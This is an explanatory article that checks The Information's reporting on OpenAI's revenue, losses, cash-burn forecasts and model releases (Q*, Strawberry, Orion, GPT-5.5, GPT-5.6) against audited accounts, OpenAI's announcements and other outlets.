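# The Information's reporting on OpenAI, checked against what happened

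## The publication, its sources and how its reports can be checked

The Information is a subscription news site that covers technology, finance and media. Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded it in San Francisco in late 2013 and still owns it. Since 2023 it has often been first with news of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reporting on its revenue and losses, the models it was developing, staff departures and its negotiations for computing power. OpenAI is a private company and does not have to publish accounts. For most of that time, much of what investors, rivals and other journalists believed about its finances came from leaks to reporters, quite often at The Information. A fair number of those stories can now be checked against leaked accounts, court testimony and OpenAI's own announcements.

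An ordinary subscription to The Information costs $399 a year. A "Pro" tier with databases and company org charts has a list price of $999 but sells for $749. At those prices, the readers are largely people in the industry. The site's "About" page carries praise from Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm was an early investor in OpenAI. Some people who read its OpenAI coverage are probably also sources for it.

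Lessin writes on the same page that the site has no venture capital or corporate owners, and that it sometimes sells things like event sponsorships to companies it covers but these deals never affect coverage. Outsiders have to take her word that the deals have no effect. This matters a little more now that the business relies more on sponsors. *The Information’s Lessin explains its growth* (Roush, 2026), based on a podcast interview with her, reports that revenue and profit both rose 30 percent in the first half of 2026 and that the growth came from advertising and sponsorship. Lessin called subscriptions "the harder part of the business." Still, the site has published many stories about OpenAI that the company would plainly have preferred not to see.

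Amir Efrati and Stephanie Palazzolo lead the coverage. Efrati, the co-executive editor, helped launch the site after nine years at the Wall Street Journal, and his biography on The Information credits him with the first report of Bernie Madoff's arrest. Palazzolo writes the site's daily AI newsletter, AI Agenda. She came from Business Insider and was previously a technology investment banker at Morgan Stanley, according to her staff page, The Information's *Stephanie Palazzolo*. Her banking experience is useful for reading fundraising documents. Sri Muppidi, Cory Weinberg, Anissa Gardizy, Aaron Holmes and Erin Woo share many of the bylines.

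### Where the stories come from

Some of the best-known numbers in The Information's reporting came from what OpenAI told its own staff. In June 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported that the company's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, a figure that chief executive Sam Altman had given employees. In July 2026, Palazzolo and Woo reported, based on information OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, seven months after the company had hoped to reach that number.

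Other stories rely on unnamed sources. In early 2026, Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion. The article attributed that figure to one person, and the comparison figure of $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to that person and one other. Disclosing the number of sources helps, but readers cannot tell whether the source for the $25 billion figure had seen accounting records or only a presentation.

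The Information also draws on documents that OpenAI gives to shareholders and possible investors. These are probably the most reliable source for what OpenAI was telling people and the least reliable for what would happen, since a company writes them to raise money. Martin Peers, a columnist who was then also co-executive editor, admitted in The Information that the staff "love getting our hands on these" because they make for good stories. In the same column, he advised OpenAI to stop issuing them.

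Finally, the reporters sometimes do their own sums with leaked figures and publish the result as analysis.

### Four kinds of claim

These sources produce claims of different kinds, and each kind can fail in its own way.

- A present fact: in June 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $3.4 billion.
- An internal plan: OpenAI was racing to launch a "reasoning" model under the code name Strawberry.
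- A relayed forecast, which is a projection that OpenAI made and the publication passed on: OpenAI expects revenue of $284 billion in 2030.
- The publication's own estimate: OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion in 2024, by a calculation the site published that July.

Reports of OpenAI's own forecasts cause the most confusion. The $284 billion figure that Peers cites would require revenue to grow about 85 percent a year for five years, from $13 billion in 2025. The advertising forecast in the same column is steeper, rising from $2.4 billion in 2026 to $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030. OpenAI only began testing ads in the product in February 2026. If the 2030 number turns out to be a tenth of the forecast, the reporters would still have been right, because they reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $102 billion, and it had. Proving the report false would require showing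 that OpenAI never made the projection or made a different one.

OpenAI aimed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed that target. A journalist who had accurately reported the target beforehand would not have made a mistake.

This is lenient on the publication in one respect. Editors choose which forecasts to print and how large to make the headline, and a reader who sees "$102 billion" may forget the words "OpenAI projects." Peers himself wondered how anyone could take a 2030 revenue forecast seriously. Still, giving prominence to an implausible forecast is a different fault from misreporting it. When the publication makes its own estimate, the reporters are responsible if it turns out to be wrong.

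### What the money words mean

Many arguments about OpenAI's finances arise because people are using different measures. Four measures come up often.

Annualized revenue is the revenue of the latest month (sometimes the latest four weeks) multiplied by 12, so it can differ from the revenue of a calendar year. The June 2024 figure of $3.4 billion means that OpenAI took in about $283 million in one month, and the $1.6 billion that the site had reported for late 2023 means about $133 million. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to audited accounts obtained in 2026 by Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and harsh critic of the company. Zitron says in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. The annual total works out at an average of $308 million a month. For a company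 that was growing fast, a month of $283 million around the middle of the year is consistent with that average, although an annual total can't prove what happened in any single month.

Even a correctly annualized figure can mislead, because companies count sales differently. In September 2026 several outlets, including Axios and Reuters, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $70 billion. In October it turned out to be about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces the gap to sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, OpenAI's rival Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's number so that investors could compare the two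 firms. The Reuters report, which KSL published as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, says instead that OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google altogether. In both accounts, the journalists had accurately reported what OpenAI indicated to investors, but the figure was $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual method would give.

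Operating loss is operating costs minus revenue, and those costs include ones that use no cash, such as pay in shares. For 2025, Zitron gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

Net loss attributable to the company is the loss after interest, revaluations and the share assigned to other owners. In 2025, on top of its operating loss, OpenAI booked a loss of $41.55 billion because the value of certain investors' claims on the company (mostly rights to convert into shares) had changed. Smaller items partly offset this, leaving a net loss of $60.35 billion. The accounts assign $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion of that to other classes of owner, which leaves $38.53 billion attributable to OpenAI. A journalist could therefore correctly report OpenAI's 2025 loss as $21 billion (operating), $39 billion (attributable) or $60 billion (net). Zitron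 leads with $38.5 billion. The operating loss is surely the better guide to how the business was doing, as the revaluation has nothing to do with selling subscriptions or training models.

Cash burn is the cash a company uses in a period beyond what its business brings in. OpenAI's loss grew when the investors' claims rose in value, and it grows when the company pays an engineer in shares, but neither uses cash. Buying equipment uses cash at once, but the cost is added to the operating loss over several years. Burn and loss therefore have no fixed relation, and a forecast of one can't be used to check the other.

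### What counts as evidence, and the five verdicts

Audited accounts and sworn testimony are the best evidence of how a story turned out, because an outside firm has examined the accounts and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Neither is perfect, and OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 and 2025 reached the public through a leak, like the stories they help to check.

OpenAI's own statements are the next way to check a report. A product launch or signed contract is usually enough to confirm that a plan was real, but a denial is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, for reasons evident in OpenAI's replies to reporters.

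Reporting by other outlets ranks third, but only if the outlet has its own source. Much apparent confirmation is one newsroom summarizing another. The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says* is not independent evidence for the $3.4 billion, since the site took the number from Palazzolo and her colleagues. The Reuters story on the $50 billion did have its own source. It also put OpenAI's annualized revenue at the start of 2026 at $20 billion, reasonably close to Muppidi's $21.4 billion.

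Later reports by The Information rank last as evidence, because using them to check its earlier ones is circular. In a June 2024 headline, The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue had doubled since late 2023, but the late 2023 figure was also its own. If similar sources had inflated both figures in the same way, the growth between them would not have revealed the error.

With that ranking, five verdicts cover the cases:

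- Confirmed: better evidence later agreed with the report in substance.
- Partly confirmed: the core of the report held up, but a date, a sum or some other detail did not, or the evidence covers only part of it.
- Overtaken: the report fitted the plans of its day, which then changed.
- Contradicted: better evidence conflicts with what the report claimed about its own time.
- Untested: nothing public settles it either way.

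When The Information attributes a forecast to OpenAI, we judge the article by whether OpenAI made that forecast. OpenAI gets the credit or blame for whether the forecast came true.

"Overtaken" is the verdict most open to abuse, because anyone can excuse a wrong report about a plan by saying that the plan changed. Plans as large as Stargate, the $100 billion supercomputer project that the site reported in March 2024, have years in which to change. The verdict should apply only where something besides the original story shows that the plan existed. Otherwise the verdict should be "untested," and some reports will probably stay untested for good. For example, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken several times in the summer of 2026 with Goodfire, a startup that studies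 the inner workings of AI models. If no purchase follows, neither company has much reason to discuss the talks publicly.

### How OpenAI replies

OpenAI tends to say little about the publication's reports and rarely addresses the reported numbers. A spokesperson told the publication that the $3.4 billion figures were "inaccurate" but did not say how, as The Decoder noted at the time. The figures may have contained an error, but given the audited total for the year, it can't have been very large unless the other months were unusual.

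OpenAI has responded similarly to other newsrooms. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, including its target of a billion weekly users. OpenAI called the story "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Neither phrase is a denial that it missed the target, and three months later Palazzolo and Woo found that ChatGPT was still just short of a billion weekly users. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the $50 billion.

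OpenAI can respond at more length when its critics are named. In October 2026, after three former employees published a letter about their firing from its safety staff, the company issued an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). But when a story comes from an ordinary leak about money, a curt denial is weak evidence against it, and the lack of a response is not evidence either way.

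### What outsiders can and cannot judge

The closest thing to an independent rating is Media Bias Fact Check's *The Information*, from October 2024, which grades the site "Mostly Factual," with high credibility and no failed fact checks. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rating is mainly about political slant and much of it draws on headlines and summaries, since the paywall hides the rest. Fact-checking organizations also seldom examine a startup's monthly revenue, so the absence of failed checks is weak evidence that the OpenAI stories are accurate. Efrati's OpenAI coverage was part of a package that won a prize in 2023 from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, but prize juries judge work long before anyone can know how a forecast or a five-year plan turned out.

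The paywall also makes the reports harder to check. Readers without a subscription usually see only the headline and a paragraph or two, and get the rest from short summaries by Reuters and others. These are generally careful, but a 200-word summary may drop the original's "could" or "as much as", which makes a hedged estimate look like a firm prediction that failed.

A worse problem is that people remember some stories more than others. A scoop that came true gets cited for years, and so does an occasional spectacular miss, but a minor report about a product that never appeared gets forgotten. The site published at least three OpenAI stories in the six days up to July 28, 2026. At even half that pace, its output on the company since 2023 would be about 300 articles. Nobody appears to have published a complete scored list of them, so the well-known cases can show what kinds of things the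 reporters get right and wrong, but any percentage given for their accuracy is a guess.

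## Revenue, losses and cash burn

Revenue is the easiest of OpenAI's numbers to check, and The Information has reported it well. In December 2023, Maria Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported, citing two people, that annualized revenue had topped $1.6 billion, up from $1.3 billion in mid-October. Some OpenAI executives expected to reach $5 billion by the end of 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's summary (2024). In *Why the New York Times' Case Against OpenAI is Stronger*, Palazzolo compared that goal to a New Year's resolution and wondered whether OpenAI shared her "tendency to overpromise."

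OpenAI beat the goal by a fifth. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and above $20 billion for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Reuters reported the same figures in *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* (2026). The $1.6 billion and the claim about what executives expected are strictly untested because the leaked accounts begin with 2024, but both fit what happened later.

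The $3.4 billion figure from June 2024, which OpenAI called "inaccurate," has better support, and I count it as confirmed. That September, the New York Times saw financial documents showing August revenue of $300 million, or $3.6 billion annualized. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion for the year (quoted in Willison, 2024), which is also the audited total.

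The match is even closer for 2025. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, working from disclosures to shareholders, reported in The Information in September 2025 that OpenAI had $4.3 billion in revenue in the first half, about 16 percent more than in all of 2024, and had burned $2.5 billion in cash. Dividing $4.3 billion by 1.16 gives $3.7 billion, so the site had in effect published the audited 2024 revenue more than eight months before Zitron obtained the accounts. Rajan reported in *OpenAI's first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* that the full-year targets were $13 billion in revenue and $8.5 billion in cash burn.

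OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, which confirms the leaked figure of $13 billion. Altman had disputed that figure when Brad Gerstner, a podcast host whose firm owns OpenAI shares, asked him how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on computing. "We're doing well more revenue than that," Altman replied, and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares, as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman may have been thinking of annualized revenue, which was already much higher by then, but his answer was wrong if he meant revenue for the year.

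### The $5 billion loss estimate

The Information's best-known figure for OpenAI's losses came from its own analysis. In July 2024, Efrati and Aaron Holmes wrote that the company "could lose as much as $5 billion this year." They based the estimate on internal financial data and information from people involved in the business. If they were right, they added, OpenAI would need to raise more cash in the next 12 months or so.

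The education company DeepLearning.AI set out the parts of the sum in *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*. OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $4 billion for inference, the computing that runs finished models for users. Training and data would cost $3 billion. Staff would cost another $1.5 billion including pay in shares, which was the site's own "guesstimate" for about 1,500 employees and works out at $1 million each. Here is how the estimate compares with the audited accounts that Zitron published in June 2026:

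| 2024, in billions of dollars | July 2024 estimate | Audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Total costs | up to 8.5 | 12.48 |
| Operating loss | 4 to 5 | 8.78 |
| Net loss, after interest and similar items | no estimate | 8.84 |
| Net loss attributable to the company | no estimate | 5.09 |

The headline matches the last row almost exactly, but only by coincidence. OpenAI reached $5.09 billion by assigning $3.74 billion of the loss to other owners, and Zitron could not tell how it had calculated the $3.74 billion. Efrati and Holmes had subtracted costs from revenue, so their figure should be compared with the operating loss, which was $3.8 billion above their upper limit.

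Revenue was within the estimated range, so the error was in the costs, mostly research. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development, nearly as much as the estimated costs of the whole company. It spent another $2 billion on marketing and administration, which the estimate included only as staff costs. The estimate of $4 billion for inference looks too high next to the audited "cost of revenue" of $2.65 billion, though OpenAI may record the cost of computing for free users elsewhere.

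Non-cash costs were large enough to explain the gap. OpenAI burned about $2 billion of cash in 2024, according to figures The Information published later, so close to $7 billion of that year's operating loss used no cash. The pattern looks similar in 2025, when the audited operating loss was $20.92 billion. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese summary by 赵, says the Financial Times's sources put the 2025 loss at about $8 billion, excluding the revaluation of investors' claims, pay in shares, computing covered by Microsoft credits and other non-cash items.

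OpenAI itself may have expected a loss of around $5 billion on a narrower measure that excludes stock pay. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, The Information reported in October 2024 on company documents in which losses on that measure could triple to $14 billion by 2026. A third of $14 billion is about $4.7 billion, presumably the expected loss for 2024.

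This only partly helps the July estimate. Efrati and Holmes had included pay in shares, so they were trying to count the full costs, and their total was about a third too low. As an estimate of cash burn, $5 billion would have been more than double the true figure. Their warning about money was right, however. OpenAI was down to $1 billion in cash before its next funding round, which came within months. The report is partly confirmed, but the publication itself got the cost total wrong by about $4 billion.

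### Forecasts of cash burn

Most of the later stories relayed OpenAI's own projections. In September 2025 Muppidi reported in The Information that the company expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had thought half a year earlier. In February 2026 the site reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $111 billion on top of that, this time through 2030. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, published on December 1, 2026, reported that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year.

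The table shows how the forecasts changed. The first three columns come from two Decoder summaries of The Information's figures, *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. A minus sign means cash going out.

| Year, in billions of dollars | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
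| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (year over) | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |

OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 rose more than fivefold in under two years, and the largest single increase came after the year had begun. Yet every version of the forecast had OpenAI generating about $40 billion of cash in 2030, even as the forecasts for the years before it worsened. The 2030 figure is therefore probably a target rather than a prediction.

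The December headline is a little less alarming when read with the next row. In February OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion over 2026 and 2027, and in December it expected to burn $85 billion over the same two years. So the company is more or less saying that some of the cash burn it expected in 2027 moved into 2026. Given how the earlier forecasts turned out, the $40 billion forecast for 2027 deserves some suspicion.

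Training costs explain much of the rise. The October 2024 documents projected $10 billion in training costs for 2026. That projection rose to $19 billion by September 2025 and $32 billion by February 2026. Inference costs quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded expectations and OpenAI had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice.

The Information's reports of these forecasts are partly confirmed, but OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was badly wrong. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI put its negative free cash flow (roughly the same as cash burn) at $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. February's figures for those years add up to $179 billion, so the outlook had apparently worsened by about another $100 billion by July. The Financial Times also found that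 OpenAI had given investors the revenue forecast in The Information's December story. The exact yearly burn figures from 2025 and February 2026 still rest largely on The Information's own reading of documents.

Its revenue forecast for the same year was too low. In both September 2025 and February 2026 the company expected $30 billion. It now expects $35 billion, and the quarters support this:

- First quarter: nearly $5.7 billion, according to a headline on the site that published 赵.
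- Second quarter: $6.7 billion, in the Reuters story that KSL carried.
- Third quarter: $10 billion, from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

That makes $22.4 billion. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A quarter at that rate brings in $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. OpenAI can therefore reach about $35 billion without growing in the last three months of the year.

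Although OpenAI beat its forecast for investors, it has also been missing its internal goals. It fell short of several monthly sales targets early in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and EconoTimes reported that the final quarter was running nearly 20 percent below internal projections. The internal targets were presumably higher than the investor forecast, so reports that OpenAI missed its targets and that it beat its forecast can both be accurate.

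The $14 billion loss projected for 2026 in the October 2024 documents has proved the least accurate projection. It excluded pay in shares. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. In November, The Next Web reported an "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, which is a fairer comparison because it probably excludes all or most pay in shares. That is nearly four-fifths of the loss projected for the whole year. It is unclear whose mistake this was, because The Information described the $14 billion as an analysis of data in OpenAI's documents, so its reporters may have done some of the arithmetic.

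In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's "adjusted gross margin," the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, had fallen from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, against a target of 46 percent. But the margin calculated from revenue and cost of revenue in the audited accounts rose from 28 percent to 43 percent. The two figures could both be right, because companies choose for themselves what goes into an adjusted margin. OpenAI may count the cost of computing for free users in its adjusted margin but book it as marketing in its accounts. That would help explain why its sales and marketing costs rose from $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion in 2025. The reported margin can't be checked until someone publishes the definition.

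OpenAI's forecast for 2030 revenue rose from $200 billion in September 2025 to $284 billion, a figure Peers found hard to take seriously. His doubts seem reasonable, though OpenAI has so far tended to beat its revenue forecasts. Altman hinted in the Gerstner interview that revenue could reach $100 billion in 2027, as Fortune (2025) also reported. Earlier forecasts had put that in 2029. OpenAI now forecasts $105 billion for 2027, three times what it expects for 2026. The advertising forecast can't be judged until the 2026 results are out.

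### The $70 billion figure

The largest public error about OpenAI's revenue started at Axios, not The Information. On September 29, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that annualized revenue had grown more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that annualized revenue was almost $50 billion.

Reporters disagree about where the $70 billion came from. Reuters reported that OpenAI indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Financial Times attributed it to attempts by OpenAI's own investors to compare the company with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) compares these versions with The Information's October 8 account, which is the most specific. In that account, one unnamed investor made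 the estimate after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. OpenAI had not disputed the earlier reports.

The usual explanation is that Anthropic counts partner sales in full and OpenAI does not. Mills quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

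But the cloud companies' fees alone are too small to produce a $20 billion gap. According to a Reuters analysis in the story that KSL carried, Anthropic pays its partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. Deducting the fees would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, while going from $50 billion to $70 billion is a 40 percent increase. For partner sales to explain the gap, cloud companies would have to be selling at least $20 billion a year of OpenAI's models that OpenAI leaves out of its own revenue. None of these accounts includes a figure for those sales.

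The quarterly revenue rules out an annualized figure of $70 billion if OpenAI counted in its usual way. At that rate, it would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August. That averages $2.1 billion a month, less than the second quarter's $2.2 billion, even though sales were supposedly taking off. An annualized figure of $50 billion fits the quarterly revenue. It puts September at about $4.2 billion, and Friar's 70 percent growth then implies $2.5 billion for June, a little above the second quarter's monthly average.

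In August, The Information and Bloomberg both reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) described that as roughly double the rate at the end of 2025. A person with knowledge of the number later told The Information that it included OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. By the same arithmetic as before, July and August averaged about $2.9 billion a month, or $35 billion annualized, so the August figure was perhaps $5 billion too high. The report was partly confirmed.

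The $70 billion may have come from an investor who added Friar's 70 percent to the published $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. This is a guess, and partner sales are another possible explanation, but it fits the numbers better than fees do.

The Information had warned readers about this kind of problem in June 2024, when it reported the $3.4 billion. Holmes and Qianer Liu wrote that only 5 percent of that revenue came from OpenAI's cut of Microsoft's sales to cloud customers. They added that Microsoft was entitled to a cut of some of OpenAI's direct sales, so net revenue "may be a little lower."

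Bloomberg reported on October 9 that OpenAI had since made the $70 billion figure a forecast, telling investors to expect at least that much annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so it would have to grow by about 40 percent in December to meet the forecast.

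## Model releases and departures of safety staff

OpenAI's accounts for 2024 did not leak until mid-2026, so reports about its finances that year could not be checked against them until then. Reports about upcoming models can be checked sooner, because it is usually clear within a few months whether the model has shipped. Departures can be confirmed sooner still, though the reasons for them can stay in dispute for years.

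### Q* and Strawberry

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. On the evening of November 22, Reuters and The Information each published a story about an OpenAI project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The two stories made different claims, though people often remember them as one.

The alarming report was Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). It said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity, and that two sources called the letter a key development before the firing. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Information covered the breakthrough but not the letter, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. The following week, Palazzolo wrote in The Information that its version was "a tad more circumspect." In her summary, senior researchers had built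 a model that could solve math problems it hadn't seen before, which was difficult for existing AI.

That technical claim has held up. Two people familiar with the project told The Atlantic that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to math problems, though they doubted it was anything to fear. When an interviewer raised the story after Altman's return, he treated it as a leak, so BGR's headline, *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*, was a fair question.

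The link to the firing is much weaker. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in its decision. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said the events had nothing to do with AI safety. An internal memo sent the morning after the firing attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance", and The Information (2023) itself quoted both phrases in the headline of its report on the memo. OpenAI's managers had reasons to play down a safety scare, so none of this is conclusive.

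The Information never reported that the letter caused the firing. But its story about a "breakthrough" came five days after the board fired the chief executive, so readers could easily connect the two. Ulanoff (2023) did so in his headline, *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company*, then admitted that it wasn't clear how worries about the research could have triggered the firing. Any such link is untested, and most of the evidence is against it.

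The project reappeared in news reports in the summer of 2024 under a new name, Strawberry. Reuters was first. Its July article, *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), drew on an internal document that its reporters had seen in May. In August, Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that Strawberry was the former Q* and that researchers aimed to launch it in a chatbot "as soon as this fall." They cautioned that it wasn't clear whether the chatbot version would be good enough to launch that year.

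On September 10, 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI would release its Strawberry model within two weeks, citing two people who had tested it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* (2024). The testers described a pause of 10 to 20 seconds while the model "thinks," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to launch new logic-focused AI model "Strawberry" soon*. Two days later OpenAI released a preview of the model under the name o1. It spends more time computing before it answers and is meant for multi-step problems in math and coding. The preview could not yet browse the web or accept files (Fortune, 2024).

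The timing and the technical claim are both confirmed, except that the link between Strawberry and Q* rests on unnamed sources. Palazzolo's 2023 column quoted Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known AI skeptic, who thought people shouldn't get too worked up about Q*. He was right that it was no threat to humanity, but the scoop was a better guide to what OpenAI would build next than he allowed. The company soon stopped releasing flagship models that didn't reason in this way.

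### Orion and the slowdown

The August story on Strawberry also named Orion, the large language model that OpenAI was developing as its next flagship. According to reports that autumn, Orion was expected to far outperform GPT-4, partly because OpenAI was training it on data that o1 had generated.

On November 9, 2024, Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati published a more sober account in The Information, "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows." Employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but the gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In some areas, such as coding, Orion might not be reliably better. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) adds that OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

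OpenAI insiders pushed back hard on The Information's story, according to the Marketing AI Institute, and Altman posted on X a few days later that "there is no wall." His angrier and more famous reply, "fake news out of control," came two weeks before the story and was a response to The Verge, which had reported on October 24 that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) quotes the rest of that reply, in which Altman accused the media of printing "random fantasy." But Orion was real, so Altman's strongest public denial of a model report was at best a denial of the date. An OpenAI spokesperson soon mentioned Orion by name in saying that it would not come out that year. The Verge had also warned that the date could slip, as Android Authority's *A powerful AI model coming soon?* (2024) noted.

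OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. Fortune concluded that OpenAI's method since 2018, training ever larger models on ever more data, had "reached the top of the curve." This is good support for the November report because Fortune had its own sources and OpenAI chose the number itself. OpenAI would surely not have called the model 4.5 if it had improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

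Fortune's evidence doesn't cover coding, so the report as a whole is partly confirmed. Its central claim was right.

Some readers took The Information's article to claim much more than it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by saying that language model development seemed to have "hit a ceiling." The Information's headline was about "GPT" models, and its second paragraph described new techniques OpenAI was working on to make up for the slowdown. One of them, o1, had been on sale for two months. Altman's "no wall" was therefore compatible with the slowdown in Orion, because the old way of improving models was yielding less but OpenAI already had another.

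### Garlic, Spud and the government's request

In early December 2025, Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had a new model code-named Garlic. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told colleagues that it was doing well against Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in coding and reasoning. Chen wanted to release a version quickly. Palazzolo took this to mean that GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 could arrive by early the next year, which she marked as the publication's own estimate with the words "we think."

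GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, which confirms the release estimate. The guess about the name and date was very good, though offering two names made it easier. The claim that GPT-5.2 was Garlic is untested. Fortune (2025) repeated it, but relied on The Information. Palazzolo's article had mentioned two models, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch and Garlic, which "may be a bigger deal." BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* suggested that GPT-5.2 might be the smaller of the two. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New ‘Garlic’ AI Model* reported that OpenAI might merge Garlic with an earlier model called Shallotpeat.

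In March 2026, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that OpenAI had finished the initial development of its next major model, code-named Spud. Altman promised staff a "very strong model" in "a few weeks," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, and Axios used the code name in its headline, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). This confirms both the name and the timing. Altman's claim in the same memo that the model could "really accelerate the economy" is much harder to check.

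The June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 is the best supported of the model stories. On June 25, Leo Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release over security concerns. Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later." Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the same request later that day, citing its own source, who named the two White House offices behind it. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

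OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which was worded more softly than Altman's memo and said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Fortune (2026), which credited The Information with the scoop, took this to mean that customers needed government clearance. So did Quartz (2026), which described a "government-curated access list" of roughly 20 partners. The general release began on July 9, after the administration approved it. The preview had started 13 days earlier, so the wait was almost exactly the couple of weeks Altman had mentioned.

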